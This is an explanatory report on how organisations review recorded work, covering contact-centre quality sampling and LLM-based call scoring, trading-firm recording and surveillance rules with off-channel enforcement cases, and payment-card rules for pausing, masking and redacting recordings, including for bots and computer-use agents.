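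Calibration makes reviewers agree with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) shows the problem in a related task, coding passages of text for research. An expert who compared human and language-model codings without knowing which was which preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several codes, the human coders agreed with one another but the expert still preferred the model's reading. The people seemed to share a cautious bias. Reviewers on a quality team could likewise agree because they all overlook the same fault. COPC's reference score is therefore a better test than consensus, provided that the reference is correct.

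The worker receives the result after scoring. Of the executives COPC Inc. surveyed, 68% said workers who failed a review were given feedback in person, although the commentary beside the chart states that failing workers miss out on in-person feedback more than half the time. A worker who disputes a mark may be able to appeal and have a second reviewer replay the recording, but many probably never do. In Call Centre Helper's survey, only 24.4% of respondents said their workers read all their scores and frequently asked for feedback, while 19.7% said theirs rarely looked at their scores.

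Coaching is supposed to be the main purpose of these reviews. COPC's separate survey of contact-centre employees found that 74% of those with a weekly one-to-one review of their performance were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45% of those with no formal review. Good employers may do more coaching, so the difference does not show that coaching caused the satisfaction. Gartner's *A New Way to QA* (2024) argues that quality teams concentrate on whether workers followed the procedure and fail to uncover why a contact went badly, which leaves the coach with little to work on.

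### What the reviews find

COPC Inc. publishes average results from the centres in its certification programmes. Reviewers found business-critical errors, which harm the company, in 14% of the contacts they monitored, customer-critical errors in 10%, and compliance-critical errors, which break a rule, in 2%. If the three averages describe the same contacts, between 14% and 26% of them contained at least one critical error, depending on how often the types occurred together.

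If a worker makes errors at these average rates, five reviews a month would find at least one business-critical error in about half of all months, but a compliance-critical error in only one month out of ten.

Centres that pay for certification may be better than most, or may define "critical" more narrowly. Managers elsewhere reported worse results. Robinson's *Over a Quarter of Customer Contacts are Low Quality* describes a 2017 poll of 89 people, in which 54% judged that at least a tenth of their contacts fell below the quality they wanted. The title exaggerates the result, since only 17% of respondents put the share at a quarter or more. Poor quality is also a looser standard than a critical error, and the respondents may have been guessing.

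A manager can report how many calls the team reviews, because the team usually has a target, but cannot know how many violations the reviewers missed, because those calls are on file as good ones. Measuring the misses would take a second, blind review of the same recordings, or recordings with known faults planted among them. A manager's answer also cannot establish whether workers behave better because someone may listen. That takes an experiment that varies the checking, like the one a company ran with telephone fundraisers.

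Managers' views on whether reviewing works depend heavily on the question. In ContactBabel's survey, 62% called their quality process very effective for evaluating workers and identifying their training needs, but only 18% said the same about using its findings elsewhere in the organisation. GetApp, a software-comparison site, repeats a Gartner finding that 88% of service leaders consider their quality processes ineffective and rarely in line with the customer's view.

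Quality scores are likely to differ from customers' judgements, because a customer wants the problem solved, while a scorecard may give more marks for reading out a required statement. ContactBabel warns that following procedure does not necessarily make customers happy. In COPC Inc.'s survey, 75% of executives said that their companies examined how quality results related to customer satisfaction, but the survey doesn't report what they found. On a related measure, 60% of the executives claimed that their staff resolved more than 60% of problems at the first contact, whereas customers put the figure for phone calls at 46%. COPC blames the gap on methods such as counting a problem as solved when the customer does not ring back within 24 hours. Quality scores could also overstate performance if nobody compares them with customers' own reports.

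About nine in ten executives said they analysed the results to find common errors (95% in COPC's summary, 90% in its chart). A random sample of a few hundred calls is enough for that purpose, since it will include any error common enough to matter.

### Scoring every contact with software

Automated scoring could make sampling unnecessary. Software transcribes each call, and a language model uses the transcript to answer the scorecard's questions, such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern. According to Gartner, managers hope automated scoring will cut costs, make scores more consistent and reduce compliance risk.

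It is hard to establish how many centres use software to score calls. In late 2021, 79% of executives surveyed by COPC Inc. said they used speech analytics, software that transcribes and searches calls, to support quality reviews. In 2024, only 35.7% of the centres in Call Centre Helper's survey had speech or interaction analytics of any kind, while 65.9% used spreadsheets for quality work. The difference is probably due more to who answered than to any change in the industry. Over a quarter of Call Centre Helper's centres had 30 seats or fewer, while COPC's respondents included large outsourcing firms. Centres that use speech analytics to search calls for a phrase also don't necessarily let software fill in the scorecard.

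More recent figures suggest that automated scoring is spreading quickly but was still far from universal in 2025. Scorebuddy's *Quarterly QA & CX Intelligence Pulse* (2026), a survey of 600 professionals by a company that sells quality software, found that 74% had evaluated a larger share of contacts in the past three months. BriefGlance's *AI Paradox*, a news item about the same survey, says that 56% of organisations rely on AI for most evaluations or as a central part of quality assurance. The second category could include centres where software only suggests calls to a human reviewer. In Call Centre Helper's 2025 survey, 44.3% of respondents chose automated or real-time review as the change they wanted most, which suggests that most of them did not yet have it.

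The most detailed test of the accuracy of automated scoring comes from a vendor, Observe.AI. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports how 18 language models scored 3,000 real transcripts on 30 yes-or-no questions. Measured against human labels, which are themselves open to dispute, accuracy averaged 82% and ranged from 66%, for a small Llama model, to 94%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the average today is probably higher.

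The 82% accuracy comes from a test balanced so that "yes" and "no" answers were equally common, which means random guessing would score 50%. In real calls, serious errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of calls contain a compliance-critical error, which is COPC's rate, and that a model is right 82% of the time whether or not a call contains one. Among 10,000 calls, it would flag 164 of the 200 with an error and 1,764 without one, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. With a model that is right 94% of the time, about one in four would be. A person still has to listen to the flagged calls before anyone disciplines a worker over them.

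Imperfect software may compare workers better than a handful of careful reviews can. If one worker has a true pass rate of 90% and another has 70%, five reviews each a month would put the better worker ahead in only about two months out of three. Software with 82% accuracy that scored 1,000 calls for each worker would report pass rates of about 76% and 63%. Both rates are too low and too close together, but with so many calls the better worker would almost always rank first.

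That advantage disappears if the software's mistakes depend on who the worker is. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested for this by changing details of a transcript that should make no difference, such as the worker's name, the formality of a phrase or a note about past performance, and counting how often the verdict flipped between yes and no. The average rate was between 5.4% and 13.0%, depending on the model. Rescoring an unchanged transcript flipped about 4% of verdicts on average, so part of the effect is noise. Swapping the worker's gender flipped about 7%. The largest effect came from showing the model earlier coaching notes, such as "needs more empathy". A worker who has had a bad month might therefore find it harder to earn a good score, even on a good call. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Scoring 1,000 calls instead of a small sample reduces random error, but it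 doesn't remove this kind of bias.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on telecom and retail conversations handled by software voice agents. They favour having the models do the routine scoring and people score the items that depend on context. All three work for Sprinklr, another vendor, so an outside test on contact-centre recordings would be stronger evidence than either study.

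Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) had a GPT-4o judge and human annotators check 522 summaries of support cases against the same three criteria, then compared both with an expert auditor's verdicts. The model matched the auditor better than the annotators did on almost every measure, even though the human verdict was a majority over three passes, and it worked about 15 times faster. However, checking a summary for missing facts is easier to specify than judging how a worker treated someone. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tested something closer to the latter by having four models score transcripts of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, three times each. All four gave higher marks for overall quality than a panel of experts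 did, so a contact centre that switches to automated scoring could see its marks rise without any change in the calls. The study also warns that consistent scores from one run to the next don't prove that a model agrees with the experts.

Another limit of all the contact-centre tests is that the software scored only conversations. Better models will not fix this, because they would still not check what the worker typed. Even if a vendor evaluates 100% of interactions, as promised, a worker who says "£40" but types 400 can still get full marks.

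## Legal texts: what trading firms must record and how they choose what to read

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States specify which conversations investment firms must keep and for how long, while other companies mostly decide for themselves which customer calls to record. Investment firms still decide how many of their records to review and how to select them.

### Europe and Britain

The European duty comes from Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms. Britain kept the duty after leaving the EU. The FCA's notes to its version, SYSC 10A, match most of the rules to particular subparagraphs of Article 16(7). The FCA last updated the chapter on 23 October 2025.

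The recording duty applies when a firm arranges deals, trades for clients or on its own account, or manages investments, but not to some other work, such as underwriting a share issue. A conversation counts if someone intends it to lead to a deal, even if none follows. If a trader quotes a client a price for bonds and the client buys elsewhere, the firm must still keep the call. Such records help investigators because a failed attempt at manipulation may leave no trade to examine. In *Market Watch 66*, the FCA also included conversations with a "reasonable prospect" of leading to a deal and, in some circumstances, conversations between colleagues.

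A firm must record conversations about deals on equipment it supplies or permits, and take all reasonable steps to stop staff discussing deals on private phones that it cannot record. If traders have WhatsApp on their own phones, the firm can either approve the phones and capture the messages, or ban the app for business. The FCA does not prohibit any particular app. A ban is cheaper, but compliance staff then have to check whether traders obey it, and they cannot do that from the archive.

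After a relevant face-to-face meeting with a client, the firm must write down the date, the place, who attended, who asked for the meeting and the details of any order. Some firms that serve mainly retail clients may take similar notes of phone calls instead of recording them. A written note preserves the terms of an order, but an investigator may later want to judge the conduct of the person who wrote it.

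The five-year retention period starts when the firm creates the record. The firm must store records so that nobody can alter or delete the original. It must tell clients that copies will be available to them for five years and to the FCA for seven, so a cautious firm may keep everything for seven years.

### A duty to review without a rate

The British rules require firms to periodically monitor their records of transactions and orders, including the relevant conversations. This monitoring must be "risk-based", but the rules set no fixed rate. It is meant only to check that the firm complies with the recording and record-keeping requirements. A compliance officer could pick 20 trades and confirm that the call or message behind each one is on file and complete, without asking whether the trader said anything improper. The duty to look for insider dealing and market manipulation comes from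 separate market-abuse law.

If the officer starts from the trades and finds one with no recorded conversation, the archive may have a gap that sampling the recordings could not reveal. This method doesn't work for conversations that led to no trade, which the firm must also keep.

A fixed review rate would be easy to check, but a firm required to review 2% of its calls could choose the shortest ones. A desk trading government bonds would also get the same scrutiny as one handling confidential takeovers. Under the present rule, a firm must be able to show the FCA its policies, procedures and management oversight on request. Because the rule sets no review rate, outsiders cannot compare firms, and heads of compliance have no target for how much to review.

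### The American rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which brought most swaps under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the country's derivatives regulator. The CFTC wrote a new recording rule for swap dealers, § 23.202, and extended an older one, § 1.35, which applies to futures brokers and others who trade on derivatives exchanges.

| | SYSC 10A (UK) | § 1.35 (US) | § 23.202 (US) |
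|---|---|---|---|
| Who must record calls | Investment firms and many fund managers | Futures brokers, retail currency dealers, larger introducing brokers, floor brokers acting for clients | Swap dealers and other major participants in the swaps market |
| Which conversations | Those intended to lead to a deal, even if none follows | Those that lead to a deal | Those that lead to a swap or a related deal |
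| Minimum storage of calls | Five years, or up to seven on request | One year | One year |
| Minimum storage of messages | Five years, or up to seven on request | Five years | Five years |

eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* gives the American storage periods in force in June 2026. Under these periods, an investigator who opens a case two years after a trade may find the emails but not the calls. This seriously limits reconstruction, since the rate-rigging investigations relied on conversations several years old.

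eCFR's *Daily trading records*, current to July 2026, covers conversations about quotes, solicitations, bids, offers, instructions, trading and prices. Unlike the British rule, it covers only those that lead to a transaction. This difference probably matters less in practice, because nobody knows at the start of a call whether it will end in a trade. A firm therefore has to record every call on the line, although it could in principle delete those that didn't lead to a trade.

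The CFTC has since loosened the rules twice. *Records of Commodity Interest and Related Cash or Forward Transactions* (CFTC, 2015) freed commodity trading advisers from recording calls. It also freed exchange members who don't have to register with the CFTC, such as some energy and farming businesses, from keeping pre-trade messages. Two years later, the CFTC (2017) dropped a requirement to store electronic records in a format that nobody could overwrite, and shortened how long dealers must keep messages that precede a swap. Dealers had needed to keep these for the life of the swap plus five years, so the period for a ten-year swap fell from about 15 years to five. The CFTC reasoned that pre-trade messages stay useful for less time than records of the trade itself.

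### The dispute over compulsory recording

Exchanges, brokers, energy companies and grain merchants objected to the CFTC's plan to make futures brokers record their calls. The CFTC replied in *Adaptation of Regulations To Incorporate Swaps* (2012) that recording would discourage firms from misleading customers over the telephone. Recording could also deter trading ahead, in which a broker who receives a large customer order first buys for the firm's own account and profits when the order moves the price. A recording shows when the order arrived, so the broker can no longer pretend that the firm bought first.

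This argument holds only if someone is likely to open the file. A customer who gets a slightly worse price is unlikely to know why, so complaints will prompt few searches. The deterrent would be stronger if the firm or the regulator routinely compared order times with the firm's own trades.

The value of recordings as evidence was less disputed. When the CFTC (2012) announced the rule, it emphasised that the rule would preserve critical evidence for enforcement investigations. The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, agreed that recordings had been very useful in such cases, but it wanted to require storage only from firms that chose to record.

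Opponents doubted that everyone needed to record. The Commodity Markets Council, a trade group, argued that written records were already enough to prevent abuse. Others pointed out that the National Futures Association already required some firms with a history of sales abuses to record their calls. This approach uses risk to select firms instead of conversations. Its weakness is that a firm must be caught before it has to record anything.

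The practical objections were stronger. CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges, said that technology for recording mobile phones was not well developed in the United States, and suggested letting firms comply by forbidding staff to take orders on mobiles. The National Introducing Brokers Association predicted that brokers who did not want to record their calls would find a way around the rule. Both comments look significant given what traders later did with their phones.

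Barclays said it sent and received more than 2.4 billion electronic communications a year, or nearly ten million each working day. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 3,300 full-time staff. The bank objected to a proposal to file every communication under the transaction and counterparty it related to, which it said staff would have to do by hand. It did not object to storing the communications. A group of energy firms estimated that the manual work would cost even a small or modest-sized commodity business more than $1 million a year.

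The CFTC made several concessions and then adopted the rule unanimously. It exempted introducing brokers, which pass customers' orders to other firms, if their revenue from that business was $5 million or less over three years. It estimated that this exempted more than 95% of them and left about 75 subject to the rule. An exempt broker still had to write down any order it received by phone. When it then called a larger firm to pass on the order, that firm would often have to record the call.

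The filing requirement took longer to settle. The CFTC's *Swap Dealer and Major Swap Participant Recordkeeping, Reporting, and Duties Rules* (2012) allowed swap dealers to leave their raw data unlabelled if they could find the relevant records by searching. Firms under § 1.35 had to link pre-trade messages to particular trades until 2015, when the CFTC removed that duty. Voitrax, a company developing software to make those links, objected that searching becomes infeasible at higher volumes, but the CFTC disagreed. The change lets these firms wait until a suspicion arises before they connect a conversation with a trade.

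### Choosing what to read

Compliance departments cannot read billions of messages, so they use software to select which ones to review. The simplest tool is a list of phrases such as "delete this" or "call my mobile". The software searches for them in every message, and in every call if the firm makes transcripts, and flags the matches. A reviewer can see at once why the software flagged a message, and a manager can explain the system to a regulator. But traders who know the list can avoid the phrases on it, and innocent messages often contain the same words. On a desk that trades guaranteed loans, for instance, a search for "guarantee" would flag too many innocent messages to be useful.

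If a word list flagged one in every 1,000 of Barclays' communications, it would produce 2.4 million flags a year, or 9,600 each working day. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them would take 40 people eight hours a day. Most of the flags would probably be false, since real violations are rare. The team can shorten the queue by excluding newsletters or by requiring two suspicious phrases in the same conversation, but either change may also remove some violations.

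A random sample of messages that the software did not flag gives only a rough estimate of how many violations the word list misses. If a reviewer reads 300 such messages and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the unflagged messages could still be violations, or about 24 million messages in an archive the size of Barclays'. A firm would learn more about whether its word list works by planting messages with known violations and counting how many the software flags.

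Some alerts depend on patterns of communication rather than words. For example, a trader may start sending files to a private email address or exchange an unusual number of calls with one competitor. A sudden fall in recorded messages can also be suspicious, because a busy trader who stops using the firm's chat system may be writing somewhere else. Holidays and job changes can cause the same fall, so someone has to check the reason.

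Surveillance teams can also start from a suspicious trade. If a trader bought shares shortly before a client's large order raised their price, a reviewer can open the calls and chats from the preceding hour. The reviewer then has a specific question to answer and far less to read. This works only if the clocks on the trading and recording systems agree closely. Section 23.202 requires dealers to record the times of quotations and trades to the nearest minute, which is too coarse to show which of two events 20 seconds apart came first. The method also misses violations that don't produce a suspicious trade, such as passing confidential information to a friend at another firm.

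A machine-learning classifier scores messages by how closely they resemble ones that reviewers have marked as suspicious, and reviewers start with the highest scores. A classifier can find wording that nobody thought to put on a list, and it can learn that "guarantee" is harmless on a loans desk. However, it has few real violations to learn from, and these are only the ones that earlier reviews caught. If reviewers have always missed a certain kind of collusion, their past decisions will train the classifier to miss it too.

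Most teams would benefit from combining these methods, but there is little public evidence on how well any of them performs. SYSC 10A requires firms to show the FCA their procedures, but not to publish how many messages their software flags or how many of those flags are false. Section 23.202 does not set a review rate or require dealers to report one. A bank may know its false positive rate fairly well, because its staff close the false flags, but it is much less likely to know its sensitivity.

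### When the conversation moves elsewhere

All of these methods fail if the conversation is not in the archive. Off-channel communication, in which staff discuss business on an app or device that the firm does not record, has been the main cause of incomplete trading records. It is easy to do because a trader on a recorded line can simply suggest continuing on WhatsApp.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began a long series of off-channel cases in December 2021 with a $125 million penalty against JPMorgan. The CFTC fined the same bank $75 million that month. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 SEC actions up to January 2025. The SEC itself reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, in figures reposted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's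 *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced separate penalties of more than $710 million against 11 institutions. By March 2024 its penalties since December 2021 totalled $1.124 billion, from 22 institutions (CFTC, 2024). The two regulators together had therefore imposed at least $3.4 billion, mostly on firms that had written policies against the practice.

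Investigators found these breaches by examining employees' personal devices, not by reading the firms' archives. At US Bank and Oppenheimer, the CFTC checked a sample of employees at each firm, and every employee sampled had broken the policy, according to Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*, on a site run by a seller of archiving software. Even a small sample is informative when the result is so lopsided. If investigators had picked ten people at random and found that all ten had broken the rule, they could be 95% confident that at least 74% of the staff had.

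In the September 2022 cases, each firm acknowledged that it knew front-office staff and supervisors were widely using unmonitored platforms, according to the National Law Review. The CFTC likewise found in its 2024 orders that some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the ban on these platforms had broken it themselves. A trader in such a firm could reasonably conclude that nobody would enforce the ban. More recording or better classifiers would not have helped, because many managers already knew about the violations and failed to act.

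Personal devices also make evidence easier to destroy. In February 2021 the CFTC charged a trader with making false or misleading statements about deleting messages from a personal device after CFTC staff had asked him to preserve them. Traders normally cannot delete the copies stored on a firm's own system.

### Did the missing messages matter?

The size of the penalties did not depend on proof that the missing messages concealed fraud. The SEC under its present leadership says that the 95 cases "identified no direct investor harm". Critics of the campaign add that texting has replaced casual conversations that firms never had to record, so applying the old rules to every text is like recording every chat in a corridor. That is a fair objection to the breadth of the rules. But the lack of identified harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators need a record of a conversation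 to tell whether it harmed a client.

In its case against Arete Wealth Management, a brokerage, the SEC alleges that some of the firm's representatives sold investments in an oil and gas scheme, later exposed as a fraud, and used text messages to hide the sales from the firm. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois declined to dismiss the record-keeping charges, observing that the representatives knew the firm banned texting. The judge rejected one of the SEC's theories, that two representatives had committed securities fraud by hiding their conduct in this way. The ruling decides only whether the charges can proceed. If the allegations are true, the prospect of review led the representatives to move their sales conversations to their phones rather than stop them.

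American policy has turned against the campaign. In September 2024 two SEC commissioners dissented from one of the cases, saying that firms seemed to have no achievable way to comply. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the agency's handling of the matter "not the way a regulator should act", as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025). Choe and Patrone found no similar SEC actions between January 2025 and March 2026, although the agency refused to undo earlier settlements and kept pursuing Arete. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined another firm $750,000 in January 2026.

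The rules may change. Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase that dates from 1961 and that the SEC has never defined, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The law firm reports that the SEC's spring 2026 agenda listed proposals on record-keeping for brokers and for investment advisers, both labelled "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the agency had scheduled them for October and might clarify or remove the phrase. Fund managers also want changes, and their trade association, the ICI, complained of vastly disproportionate penalties for texting in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). A narrower rule would reduce breaches even if nobody changed what they wrote, so a later fall in reported breaches would not show that traders had returned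 to recorded channels.

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found in its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) that all the firms in its sample had taken steps to improve, but most were still detecting breaches of their own policies. The sample was 11 wholesale banks, eight of which disclosed a total of 178 breaches over 12 months, according to A-Team Insight's *FCA Off-Channel Comms Survey Reveals 41% Senior-Level Incidents*. The FCA cautions that a breach of a bank's policy may not breach FCA rules, since a bank can forbid more than the law does.

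People at director grade or above were involved in 41% of the breaches, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff with access to confidential deals they made up. The total of 178 breaches is just as hard to interpret. Three banks disclosed none, which may mean that their staff kept to the approved channels or that the banks were worse at detecting breaches.

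## Standards: pausing and redacting recordings to protect card numbers and passwords

Contact centres deliberately leave gaps in their recordings because a complete recording of a card payment contains information that the company is not allowed to keep. For example, a customer might exchange a faulty phone for a more expensive one and pay the £60 difference by card. The audio would capture the customer reading out the card number, expiry date and three-digit security code, and the screen video would capture the worker typing them, so anyone who stole the recording could use the card.

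### What a company may keep after a payment

The main rules come from the card industry, not from legislators. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, covers organisations that handle card payments, which answer to the card companies and their own banks for complying with it. A company with a business reason may store the card number if it makes the stored number unreadable, for instance by encrypting it or removing some of the digits. The rule is stricter for "sensitive authentication data", which includes the security code, the PIN and the full contents of the magnetic stripe. Once the company learns whether the payment went through, it may not store any of these, even encrypted. Only card issuers and the firms that support them are exempt.

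A security code in an audio recording breaks this rule, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* The company should try to keep the code out of the recording and, if it can't, delete the code as soon as the payment is authorised. A company with a legitimate reason why it can't delete the code needs other safeguards, such as yearly risk assessments and controls that stop anyone searching the recordings for codes. The council adds that a customer's permission does not allow the company to keep the code.

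Those safeguards can make a recording almost useless for routine review. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Protecting Telephone-Based Payment Card Data* (2018) suggests taking the recordings off the network, locking them in a safe and requiring two people to open them. A quality team that needs five calls a month for each worker is unlikely to retrieve them this way. PCI DSS doesn't override laws that require firms to keep their calls, so a firm bound by such a law has a strong reason to avoid recording the code.

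### Pausing by hand or by software

With a manual pause, the worker takes the order, stops the recording and asks the customer to read out the card details. The worker types them in, restarts the recording and tells the customer that it is running again. If the worker forgets to pause, the card's security code ends up in the archive. If the worker forgets to restart, the recording will lack the rest of the call, including any promise about delivery or returns, and the company may have broken a law that requires it to record the call.

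The PCI Security Standards Council recommends regularly checking paused recordings for card data, preferably every week. A supervisor who listens to them can notice a card number that should not be there, but cannot hear what was said before a late restart. Small samples are also likely to miss rare leaks, whereas software that searches transcripts for long runs of digits could check every call.

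An automatic pause links the recorder to the payment program. The recording stops when the worker opens the payment page or clicks on a card field, and restarts when the worker submits the payment or moves to the next screen. Workers don't have to remember to pause it, but the timing can still be wrong. If a customer starts reading out the card number before the page opens, those digits will be recorded, and if the worker leaves the page open, the recording will miss the end of the call. If a redesign of the page breaks the trigger, the system will record every customer's card details until someone notices. The Council also warns that an automatic pause stops working if workers can get round the normal steps, which someone could do by writing the number on paper and typing it in later.

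When the 2018 guidance came out, the payment-security vendor PCI Pal reported that 60% of organisations still paused recordings. Eckoh, another vendor, says that many contact centres still do, and that both manual and automatic pausing systems often fail. Both companies gain if contact centres give up pausing, so an independent failure rate would be more convincing.

### What a pause hides from the reviewer

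The recording pauses while the worker takes payment, so a reviewer cannot hear whether the worker repeated the price or see whether the worker typed 60 or 600. The payment system records the amount, which the reviewer can compare with the price quoted before the pause. But nothing else records what the worker said, so the reviewer will probably never know if the worker pressed the customer to add insurance during the pause.

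Pausing protects card details from thieves who get into the archive, but the worker still hears every digit and could copy the number down without the recording showing it. Some organisations therefore take payments in a secure room, where the Council's guidance recommends banning personal devices and replacing pens and paper with small whiteboards.

A manual pause also lets the worker choose what goes unrecorded. A dishonest worker could pause a minute early, mislead the customer about the contract and restart after the payment. If violations happened at random and half fell within pauses, doubling the number of reviews would make up for the loss. But if the worker can put every violation in a pause, reviewers won't catch any, however many recordings they check. The recording won't settle a complaint either, because the disputed promise is missing.

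It is unclear how often workers bypass a pause. The Council's telephone guidance mentions the possibility but cites no case of a worker doing so for gain.

Companies could spot abused pauses more easily by logging when each pause starts and ends and comparing those times with payment system records. If a card payment usually takes 50 seconds, a four-minute pause should be checked, as should any pause in a call without a payment. Software can find both without anyone listening to the calls. Many of the long pauses will turn out to have an innocent cause, such as a customer looking for their wallet.

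### Masking the digits and recording the rest

Keypad masking avoids most of these problems and is clearly better for review than a pause. The customer types the card number on the phone's keypad, where each key makes a tone that identifies the digit. A device replaces the tones with a flat sound before they reach the worker or the recorder, and the worker's screen shows asterisks, so the worker never learns the number. The customer and worker can keep talking throughout, and the reviewer hears everything except the digits.

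Card numbers can still leak into a recording when keypad tones are masked. Some devices take a moment to recognise a tone and let the start of it through, which the industry calls "bleed". If the masking blocks digits that the payment system needs, the payment fails, and the worker may ask the customer to read the number aloud while the recording is still running. Some customers cannot use a keypad because of a disability, so the company may also need a safe way to take spoken numbers.

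Screen recorders can blank chosen fields before they save the video. This doesn't affect the audio, and it misses card numbers that the worker pastes into a notes box, and any new field that the recorder hasn't been set to hide. If the blank area is too large, it may cover the refund amount, which the reviewer needs to see. Some systems save the whole screen and black out the card details during playback for everyone except managers. This limits who sees the details, but the recording still contains them, so it doesn't make keeping a security code acceptable.

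A recorder that hides every field except approved ones is safer than one that saves every field except marked ones, because an oversight then inconveniences the reviewer instead of exposing a card number or password. The same choice arises with tools that replay visitors' clicks on a website. The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on these tools in *Session replay* (2026). Its draft would have them block passwords and payment data by default, according to Clifford Chance (2026). The draft concerns website visitors, not workers, but the same default would suit a contact centre.

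Redaction removes the digits after the call. Software transcribes the recording, looks for card numbers and codes, and silences those parts of the audio. It may miss a number if the customer says "double four" or stops halfway to correct a digit. It may also silence an order number that looks like a card number, and the company cannot recover it once the original recording is deleted.

Redacting the day's calls overnight is too late for a payment made at noon, because PCI DSS requires the company to delete the code immediately after authorisation. Any backup made before the redaction will contain the code too. PCI DSS sets no fixed limit on how long a company may hold the code before authorisation, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, can sensitive account data be stored before authorization?*, but the company must protect it and the card companies may have their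 own rules.

### Passwords and card numbers in bot logs

A software bot logs in to programs and handles the same accounts as contact-centre staff, though it doesn't hear customers read out their card numbers. Companies commonly keep its passwords in a credential vault, an encrypted store from which the bot fetches each password as needed. This keeps passwords out of the script, where anyone who edits the bot could read them. Once the bot has fetched a password, however, a recording could still capture it. Screenshots seldom reveal passwords because most login pages show dots in their place, but a text log of everything the bot types could contain them in full.

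A technician who switches UiPath to more detailed logging to find out why refunds are failing could fill the log with customers' card numbers. PCI DSS explicitly applies to troubleshooting logs, and it lists debugging logs, trace files and crash dumps among the places to check for stored security codes. After finding the fault, the technician should switch back to less detailed logging and delete the log.

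The designer can add messages to the default log with the order number, the refund amount and the last four digits of the card, which makes the log more useful to a reviewer without that risk. PCI DSS allows staff with no special need for the full card number to see its last four digits and the first digits, which identify the bank. These are usually enough to match a refund to a card.

Companies can limit the damage from a leak both by restricting who can open bot recordings and by deleting them early, as UiPath does. PCI DSS also requires companies to check at least every three months that they have deleted card data once its storage period has ended.

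### When a computer-use agent reaches a login page

A computer-use agent complicates masking because it works from screenshots and may need to see the page that the recorder would hide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes one solution, used in a product that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. When the agent reached a login page, it stopped and asked the user to take over the browser. The system took no screenshots while the user typed the password, and the agent continued after the user handed back control.

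This is a form of pause and resume, but the user, rather than the agent whose work the recording is meant to check, controls the pause. The method fails if the user types the password into the chat, which OpenAI advised against. It also needs someone at the keyboard, so it would not suit an office that leaves an agent to process refunds overnight.

Handing the browser to the user for login keeps the password out of the screenshots, but they resume once the user is logged in and can show emails, orders or bank details. The browser also kept its cookies, so the login could last into later sessions. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that access to sites where the user is logged in brought new risks (quoted in Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*).

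OpenAI kept the screenshots until the user deleted the chat, so a customer's account details could stay in an employee's chat history for months. It removed the screenshots within 90 days of the deletion. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a consultancy's guide updated in September 2026, gives the same 90-day limit for ChatGPT's newer cloud browser. A few authorised OpenAI staff and contractors could open the screenshots for purposes such as investigating abuse. The logs that OpenAI supplied to employers' compliance teams contained the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as clicks.

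For payments, it may be easier to replace the card number an AI agent uses than to hide it in the recording. In its principles for AI systems, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests giving them single-use card numbers or payment tokens, which stand in for the real card. The company can also limit how much the agent spends, with which merchant and for how long. An expired card number is of little use to a thief, so the recording could continue through the payment. The Council also recommends giving each AI system its own login, which the company can cancel, and logging its prompts and reasoning where possible. If someone put a customer's card number in a prompt, it would then appear in the log too.

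### How much of a worker's day an employer may record

Data-protection law can restrict recordings even when they contain no card details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and the CNIL has applied this strictly to call recording. In June 2024 it fined a call-centre operator that recorded every call for training, evaluation and disputes, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of such fines. The CNIL found that recording a random selection would have been enough for training. It also fined a telephone clairvoyance service €250,000 for breaches that included systematic recording, as reported in the CNIL's *Online clairvoyance*.

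The CNIL's approach does not weaken random quality checks. If the imaginary refund centre recorded only the 160 randomly chosen refunds that its team reviews, it would find just as many wrong ones. But it would have recordings of, on average, fewer than one of the month's 50 wrong refunds instead of about 40, so it could rarely use a recording to settle a complaint. It also could not use software to pick out the riskiest calls, because it would not have recorded most of them.

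The CNIL is stricter about screen recordings. An employer may combine a worker's screen video with the call audio only for training, according to Freshfields' *Recording employees’ computer screens and phone calls for training*. The CNIL considers the combination disproportionate for evaluating staff or combating internal fraud, two of the main reasons a company might want it. The video may show only the relevant business program, and it must stop when the worker hangs up. A French employer that followed this guidance would have no video of the notes and paperwork done after a call. Employers also may not use constant screen sharing or keystroke recording, according to Service-Public.fr, the French government's information site.

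French employers must also tell workers the periods when someone may listen to their calls, according to the legal publisher LégiSocial. Random checks can still work, because workers don't know which calls the reviewer will choose. LégiSocial adds that the CNIL recommends keeping the reviewer's notes for a year at most.

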